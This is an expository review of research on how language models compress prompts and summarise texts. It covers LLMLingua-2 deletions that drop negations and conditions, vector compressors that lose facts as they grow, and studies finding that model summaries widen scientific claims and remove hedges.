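On MeetingBank, LLMLingua-2 kept a third of the transcript, which was almost as useful as the whole for answering questions. It beat GPT-4's deletions, which scored 84.9 with 41% of the text. However, the questions suit a method that keeps nouns and numbers. GPT-4 wrote them, with instructions to make the answers short, and the researchers kept only those whose answers appeared in the transcript, so few are likely to depend on words like "may" or "unless".

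The LongBench scores make the shortening look better than it is, because the model could already score 23.5 with hardly any text. Reading the full documents added 20.5 points. Reading a third of the words added 18.9, or 92% of that gain, and reading a fifth added 15.6, or 76%. In the maths test, the program shortened worked examples that show the model how to set out an answer, so a missing word does little harm.

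Pan and colleagues also had GPT-4 rebuild transcripts from the shortened versions. They concluded that LLMLingua-2 loses "no essential information", but the two examples they print don't support this. In one, a speaker starts to say that a programme operates in over 20 counties and corrects this to 28. The shortened text reads "20. 28 counties", and GPT-4 turned it into "20 out of 28 counties". The speaker also says the programme has been in California for three and a half years, but in the rebuilt version the speaker has been with the programme for that long.

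The other example concerns a petition about medical marijuana. The council is to approve "one of the following three alternative actions". LLMLingua-2 deleted "one of the following", and in GPT-4's version the council can approve all three.

### Why a deletion can widen or reverse a claim

"A red car stopped" entails "a car stopped", but "no red car stopped" does not entail "no car stopped", because a blue one may have. Deleting "red" makes the description fit more cars, which weakens a claim that at least one such car stopped but strengthens a claim that none did. Linguists call a position in a sentence *upward entailing* if a more general term can safely replace a more specific one there, and *downward entailing* if only the opposite replacement is safe. "Every" and "if" also create downward-entailing positions. "Every red car stopped" doesn't entail "every car stopped", and a gate that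 opens if a red car arrives may stay shut for cars of other colours.

Other deletions remove the limiting word itself:

| Source | After deletion | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The tablets do not cause drowsiness. | The tablets do cause drowsiness. | The claim is reversed. |
| The tablets may cause drowsiness. | The tablets cause drowsiness. | A possibility has become a fact. |
| The lease renews unless the tenant objects. | The lease renews. | The exception has gone. |
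| Only members may vote. | Members may vote. | Nothing rules out other voters. |

The first three deletions create unsupported content. The last is an omission, since people normally take "only members may vote" to imply that members may vote. A program that works word by word can also delete "unless" alone. This leaves "the lease renews the tenant objects", and a reader has to guess whether the missing word was "if", "when" or "unless".

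Forbidding the program to delete listed words such as "no" and "unless" would not be enough to preserve meaning. Niu and colleagues mention that their program could easily freeze chosen words, and some earlier systems had handwritten rules to guard against changes in meaning. In "no red car stopped", however, the ordinary adjective "red" also needs protection because of the "no" before it, while a summary can safely drop "red" from "a red car stopped". To tell these cases apart, a program has to work out which words each negation or condition applies to.

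### Testing the shortened text itself

*An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of shortening prompts, including LLMLingua-2, on 13 data sets and looked for false statements in the models' responses. All six methods increased false statements somewhat, mainly because the shortened prompts lacked information.

For comparison, deleting half the words at random reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 34% to 3%. When models rebuilt the texts from random selections, the results scored 0.93 out of 1 on BERTScore, which compares two texts using embeddings. LLMLingua-2 got 0.94 on BERTScore and 22% on accuracy, so BERTScore barely reflected the large difference in accuracy. Another test uses logical expressions, in which losing a "not" can change the answer. The models got only 52% of these right with the full prompt, about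 the same as guessing, so this test was unlikely to reveal any damage.

Like *LLMLingua-2*, *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (2025) treats deletion as safe by design. It tests how much information survives, but only for a method that compresses text into vectors. It excludes LLMLingua, the predecessor of LLMLingua-2, on the grounds that such methods add no new content.

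*EffComp* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It presents a compressor that only extracts text. Three small commercial models judged whether the source entailed each shortened version. The average hallucination rate was 25%, compared with 34% and 53% for two compressors that write their own text. The judges may have misread some fragments, so the exact rates are uncertain, but barring new words seems to have reduced unsupported content without eliminating it. The test does not check whether the shortened version entails the source, so it does not detect omissions.

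*KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the other direction. A third of its 4,102 cases are about qualifiers. In each of these, one fact holds only under a stated condition, and another paragraph explains that it does not hold otherwise. The compressor receives a question along with the text, and its output passes only if it preserves the condition and every fact needed to answer. The names are fictional, so no model can supply a missing fact from memory.

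Two extractive compressors passed in only 4.5% and 2.5% of these cases, even though they kept about 8% of the text, roughly twice as much as Gemma 4 31B. Gemma, an open Google model that writes its own text, passed in 71.2%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 70.0%. A model that can rewrite can probably attach a condition to a claim in a few words, whereas an extractive program has to find and keep both passages. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the instructions to Gemma and Claude stressed keeping qualifiers. Man and colleagues also did not test LLMLingua-2, whose output is usually much longer than these summaries, which were made for a particular purpose.

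### What a reader model recovers and what it guesses

A deletion does no lasting harm if the reader can work out what is missing. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (Zou, Tong and Li, 2026) tested this by deleting parts of BBC News articles and asking Gemini, Google's model, to rebuild the originals.

One sentence reports that Labour and the Liberal Democrats think a rival party's sums "do not add up". A program that deletes the most predictable words reduced it to "and Liberal said the sums do add claim would cut frontline". Gemini correctly restored "Labour", "Democrats", "services" and the missing "not". It presumably inferred the "not" from the way politicians talk about each other's budgets. If the parties had agreed that the sums do add up, deletion could have left the same words and the same guess would have been wrong, so no reader can reliably tell from the shortened text which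 the original said.

Another sentence says that Kathleen Turner won a Golden Globe for *Romancing the Stone* in 1985. From "Swash adventure Rom Douglas's Kathleen 1985", Gemini recovered the film's title and Turner's surname, which it can only have known from elsewhere. It lost the award and wrote that the film "was released in 1985". (The film came out in 1984.)

How much a model can recover depends on what the deletion leaves behind. One method removes spaces and vowels first, then whole words, so that "documentation" becomes "dcmnttn". With half the characters gone, 13.5% of the names of people, places and other entities were still intact in the shortened text, but 76% were present after Gemini rebuilt it, because the remaining consonants limit what a word can be. A second method deletes whole words according to how common they are in English. It left 61.6% of the names intact, and Gemini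 raised this only to 72.2%, because a deleted name leaves no letters to work from. When the vowel method cut articles to 10% of their original length, 88% of the names in the rebuilt versions had no match in the source.

Zou and colleagues deleted text using two methods that take account of word frequency. Four annotators, who did not know how much had been deleted, then compared 54 rebuilt passages with their originals to find out whether facts survived as well as names.

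| Text kept | Facts intact (two methods) | Facts distorted | Facts missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% and 58% | 35% and 29% | 18% and 13% |
| 30% | 16% and 26% | 31% and 43% | 54% and 32% |
| 10% | 1% and 5% | 12% and 24% | 88% and 71% |

At half length, more of the damaged facts were distorted than missing. Distortion is worse for readers, who may notice a gap but have no reason to question a fluent sentence with the wrong name in it. Only four complete inventions were confirmed among the 54 passages. BERTScores were again too high. The passages rebuilt from 10% of the text still scored about 0.84, although only 3% of their facts had survived.

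Even light deletion loses some facts. When the word-frequency method kept 90% of the text, 91% and 93% of the facts survived by two model judges' assessments. Stahlberg and colleagues' annotators cut slightly more than a tenth of the text, with mostly harmless losses. Light deletion also saves little storage. Lossless compression of the kind used in zip files reduced the articles to 51% of their size, and deleting a tenth of the text first reduced them to 47%.

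LLMLingua-2 worked fairly well as the deletion program. When it left 57% of the characters, Gemini's versions contained 86% of the original names, but 12% of the names in them had no match in the source. Zou and colleagues recommend only light deletion for text that will serve as an AI agent's memory, because nobody will have the original to compare it with. They also suggest storing names, quantities and commitments separately and unaltered.

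### SemanticZip and protected content

Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *SemanticZip*, turn similar advice into a general scheme. They divide a text into a protected part, which must be preserved exactly, and a lossy part, which a model may compress into a code and later expand. For a request to plan a trip to Lisbon, the protected part might record that the traveller has a severe peanut allergy, won't rent a car and can spend at most 1,200 euros. In the lossy part, "four days" might become "4d" and "a moderate budget" might become "$mod".

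Negations, refusals, exact numbers, and legal, medical and safety-related facts belong in the protected part. Background, style and anything predictable can go in the lossy part. Doubtful items should be protected, because erasing a binding condition is worse than wasting some space. Under this rule, a side constraint such as "delete nothing until I confirm" would never reach the compressor, whereas LLMLingua-2 can lose such instructions from an agent's history.

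Trukhina and Vashkelis tried six ways of shortening each of five requests. A second model, which had not seen the originals, listed the commitments it found in each version. Each commitment has a weight from 1 to 5, and the main score, weighted atom recall, is the weight of the recovered commitments divided by the weight of all commitments.

| Format | Tokens saved | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
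| Careful prose | 19% | 0.96 |
| Compact labelled fields | 39% | 0.87 |
| Abbreviations and symbols | 47% | 0.80 |
| Emoji | 35% | 0.70 |

The table leaves out two more formal notations, from which the second model recovered almost as much as from the prose, but which saved little or no space. The prose version is the closest to a condensation. The errors from the abbreviated version were mostly missing commitments, not invented ones, since 97.5% of what the second model listed from it was correct.

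An average like this can hide the losses that the scheme should prevent. Suppose a request contains an allergy with weight 5 and ten preferences with weight 1 each. A version that omits only the allergy scores 10/15, or 0.67, the same as a version that keeps the allergy but omits five preferences.

Trukhina and Vashkelis call the work a pilot. They wrote the five requests, the short versions and the lists of correct commitments themselves, and they used one model to do the expanding. They tested each format separately and didn't divide any request into protected and lossy parts, so it is still unknown whether the division works in practice. The division depends on a person or a model recognising every binding condition before shortening starts.

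## Larger compressors that kept fewer facts

In *When Less is More*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a case where larger models seemed to lose more facts when compressing a text. Their largest models reproduced the wording of passages at least as well as the small ones but scored lower on questions about what the passages said. They call this the Size-Fidelity Paradox.

The experiment compresses text into a set of vectors (long lists of numbers), which only another model can read, and then converts the vectors back into text. It doesn't test condensation or summarising.

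### From passage to vectors and back

The first model, the *compressor*, turns a passage of L tokens into M vectors, where M is much smaller than L. The second model, the *decoder*, reconstructs the passage from the vectors. The compression rate is L/M. Guo and colleagues cut their texts into pieces of 256 tokens, so each piece becomes 64 vectors at a rate of 4, 16 vectors at a rate of 16, and 4 vectors at a rate of 64. Each vector contains between 1,024 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the compressor, so it can carry information about many words.

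To get the vectors, the researchers add M special markers to the end of the piece and take the compressor's internal state at those positions. A small converter then adapts the vectors to the decoder, a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters. Training changes only the compressor and the converter. It rewards them for vectors that help the decoder to do two things, reconstruct the piece and predict the text that follows it:

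Loss = − Σ (t = 1 to k) log P(xₜ | x₍<t₎, Z) − Σ (t = k+1 to n) log P(xₜ | x₍<t₎, Z)

Z stands for the vectors, xₜ for the correct token at position t, and x₍<t₎ for all the tokens before it. P is the probability the decoder gives the correct token. The first sum covers the k tokens of the compressed piece, and the second covers the continuation. A token the decoder predicts with certainty adds nothing to the loss, one with a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 1/100 adds 4.6. The loss does not depend on how much a token matters to the meaning, so a "not" with a probability of 1/2 adds as much as a comma with the same probability.

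### Overwritten facts and changed relations

In *knowledge overwriting*, the model replaces what the source says with something it learned in training. For example, "the white strawberry" becomes "the red strawberry", and a passage about the blue-banded bee becomes one about the honey bee.

Guo and colleagues call the other failure *semantic drift*. The reconstruction is fluent and on topic, but it changes who did what, what an exception covers or how two things are related. For example, "Alice hit Bob" becomes "Bob hit Alice". A sentence saying that the dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin, becomes one saying that Thorin is funny and the dwarves are not. Overwriting is also a kind of drift, so "relation errors" is a clearer name for this failure.

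The test for overwriting uses 1,954 passages that contain a deliberately false statement, such as that Einstein was born in France. Each passage has one question about the altered fact. The right answer is the one in the passage, and the wrong ones include what most people would say from general knowledge.

For relation errors, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, write 20 questions about each of 1,047 passages. Fifteen have an answer that appears word for word in the passage, and five have no answer there. The questions fall into seven kinds. The scores below are for two LLaMA compressors at a rate of 4, on passages from ordinary web pages:

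| Kind of question | What it asks for | 1B compressor | 90B compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main topic | The central subject | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Entity list | Several items that the passage lists | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Predicate exactness | The exact verb or phrase for an action | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Relation anchor | A stated reason, contrast or effect | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Coreference | What a word such as "it" or "these" refers to | 0.74 | 0.54 |
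| Role binding | Who did something, or who was affected | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Modifier scope | A qualifier, such as a degree or a restriction | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The bigger compressor did worse on all seven. Both compressors scored at least as well on questions about qualifiers as on any other kind, even though qualifiers are easy to lose when a program deletes words.

### What happened as the compressors grew

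Guo and colleagues trained 27 compressors, from nine models at three rates each. Five of the models belong to the Qwen3 family and four to LLaMA 3.2. To measure how closely the reconstructions matched the original wording, they used BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how many short sequences of words two texts share. These are the results at a rate of 4:

| Compressor | Word overlap (BLEU) | Altered facts | Relations |
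|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA 1B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA 3B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA 11B | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA 90B | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Judging by word overlap alone, a reader would choose the 32B and 90B compressors, which have the lowest scores on both sets of questions. Other standard measures would lead to the same choice. Among the five Qwen3 compressors, the 32B model scored highest on BLEU, two other measures of overlap and BERTScore, although BERTScore ranged only from 0.995 to 0.998.

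At this rate, size makes almost no difference up to 8 billion parameters. The whole decline comes from three models above that size, Qwen3 32B and the two larger LLaMAs. The main tables give no margins of error, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

At a rate of 64, the best size is in the middle. LLaMA 3B scores 0.62 on altered facts, while 1B and 90B both score 0.53. Similarly, Qwen3 4B scores 0.62, while the smallest and largest Qwen3 models both score 0.52. So even within this experiment, larger compressors don't always keep fewer facts. The relation scores at this rate are also close to the bottom of the scale. LLaMA 90B gets 0.24 on the web pages, while a program that called every question unanswerable would get 0.25.

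### Can both scores be right?

The 90B compressor's word overlap on web text is hard to reconcile with its answers to questions. Its BLEU score is about 0.97, which is what a 200-word passage would score with two separate words replaced. Yet it fails 41% of the relation questions about web pages, or roughly eight of the 20 for each passage. It also fails 43% of the questions about the main topic, which two wrong words would rarely hide.

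Part of the explanation may be that the two scores come from different passages. The BLEU score covers more than four million pieces of web text, while the questions cover 449 passages that the researchers selected for difficulty. They discarded any passage on which all five Qwen3 compressors scored above 0.8 at a rate of 16. Removing these easier passages lowers the scores and probably widens the gaps between models.

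Guo and colleagues also mark strictly, counting any departure from the source's wording in an answer as a loss. This is reasonable for a system meant to reproduce text exactly, but a condensation has to change the wording, so some of these errors would be acceptable there. However, a BLEU score of 0.97 leaves little room for paraphrase.

A more serious possibility is that the vectors contain the facts but the decoder cannot use them to answer questions. The training objective rewards copying out a passage and continuing it, and includes no questions. If the decoder answers directly from the vectors, a large compressor could score low without having kept fewer facts, because its vectors are better suited to copying than to answering.

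*Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) describes a test that could help to settle whether larger compressors' vectors hold less of the source. It freezes a trained compressor and trains a new, small decoder from scratch to reconstruct text from the vectors. The new decoder starts with no knowledge of the world and no training in reading vectors, so its success depends much more on what the vectors contain. The paper uses the test to compare compression methods, but it could also be used to compare small and large compressors trained in the same way.

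Guo and colleagues also tried other decoders, all of them existing models. Qwen3 32B still scored lower than Qwen3 4B when each was paired with a decoder of its own size, for example 0.74 against 0.81 on one set of altered facts and 0.55 against 0.63 on relations in web pages. So a mismatch between a strong compressor and a weak decoder can't fully explain the gap.

### Rank, entropy and other explanations

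Guo and colleagues link overwriting to how widely the vectors spread out. They measure this with the *effective rank*, which is roughly the number of independent directions that the vectors use:

erank = exp(− Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

σᵢ is a measure of how far the vectors extend in direction i. If they extend equally in three directions and not at all in any other, each p is 1/3 and the effective rank is 3. If nearly everything lies in one direction, it is close to 1. The idea is that widely spread vectors tie the decoder less firmly to the particular facts of the source, which leaves more room for what the model already knows.

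The effective rank grows with model size, from 857 for Qwen3 0.6B to 1,169 for Qwen3 32B. But the larger model's vectors have five times as many dimensions, so the rank falls from 84% to 23% of the dimensions available. Whether larger compressors spread their information more widely therefore depends on whether one measures the rank itself or its share of the dimensions.

The main evidence in the February version of the paper was a correlation of −0.93 between effective rank and accuracy on altered facts, measured at successive stages in the training of a single 0.6B compressor. After an early peak, the rank fell as training went on. Training would also be expected to improve accuracy, so the two could be correlated without either affecting the other.

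The revised version adds a better test, which changes the rank directly. The researchers took the vectors of Qwen3 8B at a rate of 16 and removed the weakest directions:

| Vectors | Altered facts | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, unchanged | 0.893 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3 8B, trimmed to 90% | 0.910 | 0.745 |
| Qwen3 8B, trimmed to 75% | 0.780 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3 4B, for comparison | 0.941 | 0.823 |

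A heavier trim does a lot of damage, but a light one closes about a third of the gap to the 4B compressor on altered facts and a sixth on relations. Excess rank may therefore be part of the problem, but most of the difference must come from something else.

The proposed explanation for relation errors is *conditional entropy*, which measures how uncertain the decoder is about each next token, given the vectors and the correct text so far. It is 0 if the decoder is certain and 0.69 if it is split evenly between two tokens. Average entropy falls as compressors grow to about 4 billion parameters and then rises again, and passages with higher entropy get fewer right answers (a correlation of −0.82). If the vectors fit both "Alice hit Bob" and "Bob hit Alice", the decoder may well pick the wrong one. But a passage that is difficult for some other reason would also produce more uncertainty and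 more errors.

The rise in entropy also fits poorly with the paper's finding that larger compressors reach a lower training loss. A lower loss means the decoder gives higher probabilities to the correct tokens, which would normally make it less uncertain.

Guo and colleagues offer a more general argument from information theory:

I(X; Z) = I(S; Z) + I(X; Z | S)

X is the source, S is its gist, and I measures how much the vectors Z reveal. The equation divides the information in the vectors into information about the gist and information about the remaining details. If the total is fixed, more information about the gist leaves less room for the details. This is true of compressors of every size, so the equation can't show that large ones devote more of their vectors to the gist.

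The first version described effective rank as "a mechanistic culprit". The revision describes both measures as diagnostic probes, not a complete causal account, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

Some simpler explanations have not been ruled out. LLaMA 11B and 90B were built to handle images as well as text, and the researchers removed the part that processes images, so the LLaMA compressors differ in more than size. All the compressors were trained with the same learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes a model, and large models often need a lower one. The compressors' low training loss suggests that training did not go badly wrong, but a learning rate that works well for reconstructing a text may not work as well for answering questions about it.

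### Other evidence on size

No one seems to have published a replication. The closest comparison is *No Mean Feat* (2025), which also compresses text into vectors and uses four sizes of Qwen3. It compares each system with the same model reading the full text, and larger models kept more of their original performance. Its usual method trains the decoder along with the compressor, whereas Guo and colleagues kept their decoder frozen. This may be why the results differ, which would fit the suspicion that a frozen decoder fails to use what the vectors contain.

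When the compressed version is readable text, larger models have generally done better. Man and colleagues, whose test of conditions and exceptions showed how much extractive programs lose, also compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. In one group of cases, a name in the question could refer to two things, and the shortened text had to keep the facts about both. Qwen3 4B succeeded in 14.4% of these cases and Qwen3 32B in 42.1%. When the text had to keep a condition along with the other facts, success rose from 26.6% to 44.6%. When the same two models produced vectors instead of text, the relation score fell from 0.83 for the 4B model to 0.69 for the 32B model.

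Larger models also made smaller mistakes. Man and colleagues looked at 991 cases in which all four Gemma models they tested lost something. The smallest model lost only one required fact in 16% of these cases, while the largest did so in 61%.

In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2026) had small models write summaries that a larger model then used to answer questions. On a set of invented patient records, replacing a 1.5B Qwen-2.5 summariser with a 7B one raised accuracy by 60% and made the summaries up to 4.6 times shorter. Replacing the 70B model that read the summaries with a 405B one raised accuracy by only 12%. For compression into vectors instead of text, *Data Distribution Matters* (2026) recommends the opposite, a larger decoder and a simpler compressor, partly to reduce computation.

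He and colleagues also estimated how much information the summaries kept by measuring how much more probable each summary was given its own source than given other sources. Larger models did better on this too. But the estimate would miss many relation errors. A summary that swaps two patients' symptoms would still be far more probable given its own records than given unrelated ones.

Both studies gave the model a question and asked for the relevant material, so they tested summarising for a purpose. That is still closer to condensing a document than compressing it into vectors is, because the output is text. On this evidence, someone who wants a document condensed has no reason to choose a smaller model for accuracy.

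Neither study tested overwriting properly. Man and colleagues used fictional names, which the models had learned nothing about. Other research shows that models can follow what they have learned instead of what a document says. In *Task Matters* (2025), models were told to ignore their own beliefs and rely only on the passage, but every model still did worse when the passage contradicted what it had learned.

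The effect can be very small when a model is given the source. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. The models were asked to express the facts in sentences, but not to shorten anything. Some lists were true, some were false and some used invented names. A model judge scored the sentences from 1 to 5 for agreement with the list, and sentences from false lists scored only 0.05 lower than those from true ones. Larger models were generally more faithful, though in English even the small ones averaged 4.70, against 4.97 for the large ones.

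In individual cases, models did overwrite information in the source. When a list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout changed the date to 1620, which is correct. An editor might welcome that correction, but the same behaviour would introduce an error if the source reported something true but unexpected, such as a white strawberry.

The size of the effect also depended on which model was the judge. Kochelka and colleagues relied mainly on Kimi K3, whose ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratings agreed less well. For the same sentences, they gave a penalty for false lists of 0.18, more than three times as high as with Kimi K3.

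## Summaries of scientific studies that widen the findings

Readers who check a summary against its source are more likely to notice a wrong date than a widened claim, such as one that extends a finding from the patients in one trial to patients in general. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They asked for summaries, not condensations, so they tested whether the claims that remained went further than those in the source. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced even the newest.

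### Three ways to widen a claim

The sources were 200 abstracts and 100 full-length articles. Half of the abstracts came from four leading medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and half from *Nature*, *Science* and two other journals that the paper classes as multidisciplinary. The full articles all reported clinical studies. Two researchers read the originals and the summaries and looked for three features: a claim about a whole category of people or things, a result in the present tense, and a recommendation. These are examples of each change, mostly in paraphrase:

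| Change | Abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a quantified claim to a general one | Among patients who had a hip or knee replaced, blood clots were more common within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin. | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations. |
| From past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. | Caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" them. |
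| From description to recommendation | The results support the use of the Mediterranean diet in patients who already have heart disease. | Doctors and patients should consider it as a preferred diet. |

Linguists call claims of the first kind *generics*. The generic "Children like sweets" leaves open whether some, most or all children do.

A text counted as generalised if it had at least one of the three features. To check the coding, a third researcher who did not know where the summaries came from coded 100 texts. Peters and Chin-Yee report agreement between 0.79 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

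### Widening a claim by cutting it

Deleting words can be enough to widen a claim. Without "red", "every red car stopped" becomes a claim about all cars. One abstract concludes that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo at two weekly doses, over 26 weeks, in young people with type 2 diabetes. It adds that the drug had no effect on body mass index. A summary that kept only "dulaglutide was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control" would use only words from the abstract, but its claim would cover any dose, any length of treatment and any patient.

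LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, kept the patient group in its summary but left out the doses, the time limit and the comparison with placebo. The summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes, although the abstract's conclusion doesn't mention safety.

### How often the models did it

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. The table shows how many of each model's summaries were generalised under three different prompts. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test every prompt on every model.

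| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

The paper's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These percentages are the figures in the table minus the 20 abstracts that were already generalised. The lowest is DeepSeek's with the plain request (46 − 20) and the highest is LLaMA's with the request for accuracy (93 − 20). Even with the plain request, LLaMA widened 71 of the 80 abstracts that were not already generalised. The newer models narrowed the findings in at most seven of 100 summaries.

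Claude models did best, and Claude 2's summaries were no broader than the abstracts. The paper also reports no significant difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although 40 of its summaries were generalised, twice the number of generalised abstracts. It reports that ChatGPT-4.5's summaries, 41 of which were generalised, were significantly broader than the abstracts. The two models differ by only one summary, and neither result would be significant under the stricter threshold in the paper's methods section.

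The widening happened almost entirely in medicine. Of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts, 88 were already generalised, so models had little room to broaden them. 88 of GPT-3.5's summaries of the 100 abstracts were also generalised. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Patricia Thaine, co-founder of Private AI, suggests testing which types of scientific claims models widen most.

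### Comparison with expert summaries

The 100 full articles allowed a comparison with people, because *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors, had published expert summaries of all of them. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds that a model's summary was generalised were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's. (The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's.)

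The odds ratio of 4.85 compares odds, not the shares of summaries that were broad. If 30% of the experts' summaries were broad, for example, the models' share would be about 68%, a little over twice as high. Yet both the paper's abstract and Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, describe the ratio as nearly five times as many broad summaries. The ratio is also an average across models that differed widely. In the regression results, it was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers used it through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. This part of the study did not include Claude.

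Peters and Chin-Yee point out that *Journal Watch* writers are specialists writing for other specialists. University press officers, who have reasons to make research sound exciting, might well do worse.

### Asking for accuracy

One of the three prompts told the models not to "introduce any inaccuracies". Across all the models, this nearly doubled the odds of a generalised summary, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced fewer. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 were already generalised. GPT-3.5 produced 122 generalised summaries with the plain request and 139 with the request for accuracy, while GPT-4 Turbo produced 141 and 151. A prompt that told the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

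Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the accuracy prompt works like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. They have not tested this, and they tried only one wording of the prompt. The instruction also didn't mention scope, tense or the people in the study, so a model could follow it in every way it had learned and still widen the claim.

Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made summaries less likely to widen a study's findings. At 0, the least random setting, the odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower than at 0.7. This result is based on 400 summaries. Most people who use a chatbot on its website can't change the setting.

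### A measure that depends on tense

Tense is a rough sign of how broad a claim is. "The treatment is effective" claims more than "the treatment was effective in this study", but few people would change how much coffee they drink because a summary replaced "did not" with "does not". Leading medical journals also tend to report results in the past tense, so some of the widening in summaries of medical studies may just be a departure from the journals' house style.

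The main count covers three categories of broad claim, but it is in effect a count of summaries that switched from past to present tense. The paper gives a breakdown for the four older models. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that introduced a broad claim where the abstract had none equals the number that switched tense. This is because a generic counts only if it is in the present tense, and recommendations are normally in the present tense too.

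The nine-word version of the dulaglutide result would not be counted because it uses "was", although it omits every limit on the finding. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers make their models summarise studies in the past tense, which would improve the scores almost automatically, whether or not the summaries restored the doses and patient groups.

It also makes the accuracy prompt look less harmful. With that prompt, GPT-3.5 changed the tense in 33 summaries instead of 23, but it turned quantified claims into generics in 31 cases either way. For GPT-4 Turbo, such generics fell from 51 to 47. These numbers can be higher than the tense counts because a model can add a generic to a summary of an abstract that already had another claim in the present tense. With the prompt, both models also turned fewer generics back into limited claims, so their summaries still became broader on balance,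 but by less than the main figures imply.

### Is a broader claim always an error?

Some broad claims are true. Science depends on reasoning from samples to populations, and patients want to know what a treatment does in general, not just what it did for the 200 people in a study. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this, and they did not judge whether the evidence supported any particular generalisation.

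In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a long commentary on the study, Grawitch argues that the study's coding detects every departure from the abstract's wording but cannot separate exaggeration from sensible inference, which limits what the study can show. Grawitch also objects to using the abstract as the baseline, because abstracts are the most compressed and guarded part of a paper. Discussion sections routinely go much further, and readers expect a summary to do some of the same interpreting. The description of abstracts as guarded fits the medical ones better than the others, most of which already contained broad claims.

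Peters and Chin-Yee reply that a summary should be judged against its source. If someone asks only for a summary of a text, any change in the scope of its claims is a fault, even if the broader claim happens to be true. The study's researchers may have limited their claim because they lacked evidence for a broader one.

The reply is convincing if the reader wants to know what the study found. A summary may leave out detail, but what remains must still follow from the source. "In a 26-week trial, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes" omits the doses, the other medicines and the result for body mass index, but it is still accurate. LLaMA's version is inaccurate because the conclusion doesn't entail that the drug is safe. Grawitch's objection is stronger when a reader asks what a study means, since the answer then has to go beyond the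 study. Even then, the summary could distinguish the study's findings from the model's inferences.

A 2026 follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, found that language models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, higher than either laypeople or experts did. If models treat general claims as more credible than people do, that could explain why they use so many in summaries. According to the paper, the models may sometimes be right, because DeepSeek often justified its ratings with related findings or an established consensus.

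### Later models and lost hedges

No later study seems to have repeated the test with the same coding. Grawitch used the three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, and the summaries did not reliably widen the findings in the same ways. One article is not enough to tell whether models have improved.

Larger studies of newer models look at related changes, especially the loss of *hedges*, which are words such as "may" and "suggests" that show how sure a writer is. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 academic abstracts, with tasks that included summarising them for a literature review. A language model acting as judge matched each finding with its counterpart in the new text and compared how certain the two sounded. Findings that a model left out did not count, so the study avoids the objection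 that summaries are supposed to omit things.

Between 15% and 25% of the matched findings changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest ratio of increases to decreases, so Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to use Claude for summaries may not apply to later versions. The judge's verdicts may be unreliable. On single sentences, the judge agreed with the average human verdict better than most individual annotators did, but the annotators often disagreed with one another, and nobody has checked its verdicts on abstracts in the same way.

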